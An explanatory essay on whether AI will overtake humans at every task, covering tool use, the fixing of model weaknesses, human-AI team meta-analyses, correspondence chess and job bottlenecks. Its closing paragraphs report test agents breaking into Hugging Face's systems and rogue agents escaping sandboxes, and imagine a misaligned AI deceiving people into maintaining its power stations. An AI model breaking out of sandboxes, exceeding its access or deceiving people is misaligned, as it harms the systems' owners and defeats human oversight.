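Tools complicate the comparison. People can't fly or navigate by sonar, but they have built aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans and sonar that maps the sea floor. If tools count, humans have overtaken birds and bats at much of what flight and sonar are for. AI could likewise use tools to make up for its weaknesses. A language model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one that can't grip a glass might design a machine that can. But tools rarely reproduce everything an animal does. A bat catches moths in the dark using only the energy it gets from eating insects, and people have had little reason to build something that does the same.

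Nobody had a reason to make humans better than chimpanzees at moving through trees, but AI companies train away their models' weaknesses because customers will pay for the result. This difference makes AI more likely to overtake people at the tasks we care about than the comparison with chimpanzees alone would suggest.

### What past repairs can show

AI has an impressive record of closing such gaps. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to largely solved within months, and smaller examples are common. The post about intelligence graphs originally cited Pokémon as a game that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't finish. The writer had to correct this because Gemini had already finished it, although it had needed hundreds of hours and a good deal of help. A commenter concluded that lists of AI's silly mistakes "have not held up well at all".

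Developers' record of fixing AI weaknesses is better evidence that they will fix the next one than that they will fix all of them. Suppose developers have fixed all 20 weaknesses that researchers have identified. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, puts the chance that they will also fix the next one at (20 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 95%, and the chance that they will fix all of the next 20 at (20 + 1)/(20 + 20 + 1), or about 51%. The rule assumes that we started with no idea what proportion of weaknesses developers can fix, and that the remaining ones are no harder to fix than the first 20.

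The second assumption is doubtful. Developers tend to work first on weaknesses that are easy to measure, such as misreading clocks, and these are usually easier to train away than poor taste or judgement. The weaknesses that remain in late 2026 are therefore probably harder to fix, on average, than those already fixed. But developers have more computing power and better AI tools each year, so a problem that was too hard in 2024 may be manageable in 2028.

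Anyone who claims that every gap will close still needs to explain how developers would handle tasks with little data and no reliable way to score results.

### How much two sets of strengths can add

As long as people and AI are good at different things, a team of the two might do better than either alone. How much better depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person is right in 80. Someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would fail only when both were wrong.

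| How their errors are related | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Both wrong | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same case | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Their errors are independent | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 98% |
| The person fails wherever the AI does | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

When their errors are independent, the person's help cuts the AI's errors from 10 to 2, even though the person is less accurate overall. In the last row, the person's accuracy is the same, but they can't correct any of the AI's errors. The average scores of the person and the AI therefore can't show whether a team is worth having.

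No real chooser is perfect. In the row with independent errors, the two disagree about 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them. Someone who always sided with the AI would therefore settle 69% of the disagreements correctly and score 90% overall, the same as the AI alone. Someone who tossed a coin would score 85%, from the 72 cases both get right plus half of the 26 disagreements. A team beats the AI only if the chooser settles more than 69% of disagreements correctly.

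This becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99% and the person's stays at 80%, the person is right and the AI wrong in only 0.8 cases out of 100. The person may still have a real strength, but the chooser must now settle more than 96% of disagreements correctly to score higher than the AI alone. Even a perfect chooser would raise the score only to 99.8%.

### Human–AI teams in experiments

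*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

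The average conceals a large difference between two kinds of case. When people were better than the AI, teams did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study, which kept the design and the accuracy of the AI the same, illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
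| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The table fits this explanation. Assuming errors were independent, people correctly settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI when identifying birds, but only about 60% when judging reviews. Siding with the AI in every disagreement about reviews would have been right 69% of the time.

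*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways people can go wrong when they work with a stronger system, such as accepting a wrong answer because the system seems authoritative, rejecting a right one because they don't understand it, and paying less attention after a long run of correct answers. The last is a particular problem because people get little practice at noticing failures when a system rarely fails.

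The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The similarity between the two analyses' results is still informative, because they used largely separate sets of studies.

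Neither analysis shows that human strengths are useless. The comparison is demanding because it assumes that someone already knows which side is better at the task and would use only that side. Most of the experiments in the earlier analysis also had people and AI answer the same question, which loses much of the benefit of their different strengths. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, the teams did slightly better than either side alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work tended to do better than those that didn't, but the studies differed in many other ways, so the division of work may not have been the cause.

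The kind of task seems to matter too. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options, but slightly better, though not significantly, when creating something such as a text or an image. In creative work, a person can supply the idea and leave the AI to fill in the details, but a single yes-or-no decision can't be divided this way.

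### The shrinking human part in chess

Chess has the longest history of human–AI teams. After Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player consults a computer. For some years a human with a computer was stronger than a computer alone. In 2005 the correspondence player Arno Nickel, who was allowed to use chess programs, beat Hydra, then one of the strongest chess computers, by two wins and a draw.

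People have had their best chance to contribute in correspondence chess, because players have days for each move and may use chess programs, known as engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which promotes a 2018 collection of such games, denies that the engine does all the work and describes research into openings as a collaboration between human and machine. Jon Edwards did this kind of research. In Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the new world correspondence champion describes a move he found in a 2017 game. Other players and engines had missed it because it seemed at first to lose a piece, and its advantage became clear only several moves deeper into the line. Edwards confirmed the move with a computer and won the game.

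Such chances became rare when engines began to use neural networks. Hans Berliner, an earlier champion, won the title with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, but won the world title with only two more, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Edwards says strong correspondence events now regularly finish without a single win.

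The draws don't prove that people contribute nothing. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two excellent teams will draw whether their strength comes from the people or the engines. A better test would be a long match between engines playing alone and people using the same engines and computing time. The forum post *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* suggests, with low confidence, that people still help by telling the engine which lines to analyse. But Edwards's account is good evidence that this help now wins far fewer games than it once did.

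People thus remained useful partners to chess engines for years after they could no longer beat them, and then most of the benefit disappeared. The Algorithmic Bridge asks whether the same will happen in every other field. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and engines can practise against themselves millions of times. A doctor's or a manager's work has none of these features, so their contribution may last longer. Chess shows that a partnership can be temporary, but it is a poor guide to how long other partnerships will last.

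### Large effects without superiority everywhere

Whether AI eventually surpasses humans at everything matters less in practice than it might seem from this debate. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that intelligence can be extremely useful without being general, and they cite human intelligence as proof. A system that did only bookkeeping, but did it better and more cheaply than any person, would change the lives of many bookkeepers.

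Most jobs combine tasks that AI does well with others that it does badly. AI's effect on employment in these jobs depends as much on demand as on how many tasks people still do better. Suppose a firm employs ten accountants and AI takes over tasks that fill 80% of their time. If the firm has the same number of clients, the remaining work is enough for only two people, and eight may lose their jobs even though AI can't do everything an accountant does. If lower prices bring in five times as many clients, there is enough work for all ten.

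A single remaining human strength can still be very valuable if nobody can finish the work without it. A project might take a person 100 hours, including 10 for something only people can do, such as inspecting a building site. If AI does the other 90 hours of work in one hour, the project takes 11 hours. Making the AI 60 times faster cuts the total only to 10 hours and one minute. Further progress at everything except the inspection would then save less than a minute, while a second inspector could cut the time by nearly half. Inspectors might become scarcer and better paid as AI improves.

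This advantage can disappear even if AI never learns the skill, because whoever pays for a bottleneck has an incentive to redesign the work around it. A warehouse can arrange its shelves for robots that would work badly in an ordinary shop, and a builder could fit sensors that make most inspections unnecessary.

AI can also be dangerous without being better than people at everything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI later reported. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun blames the year's rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test AI. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the damage, but an agent that gets through a leak needs to be good at breaking into computers, not at folding laundry. LeCun also argues that being intelligent doesn't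 make something want to dominate. That claim is about an AI system's goals, and it would apply equally to a system with no weaknesses.

One commenter on the post about intelligence graphs hopes that uneven abilities will make AI safer, because a system whose goals conflict with ours might make serious errors of judgement before it became too powerful to stop. This could happen, but the errors might do great harm, and the system's weaknesses might be irrelevant to its goals. A human strength would offer more protection if AI depended on it. For example, a system that relied on people to maintain its power stations would have a reason to keep those people alive and cooperative, but only until machines could do the maintenance. In the meantime, the system could pay people for the work or deceive them into doing it, and persuasion is already one of the things AI does best.
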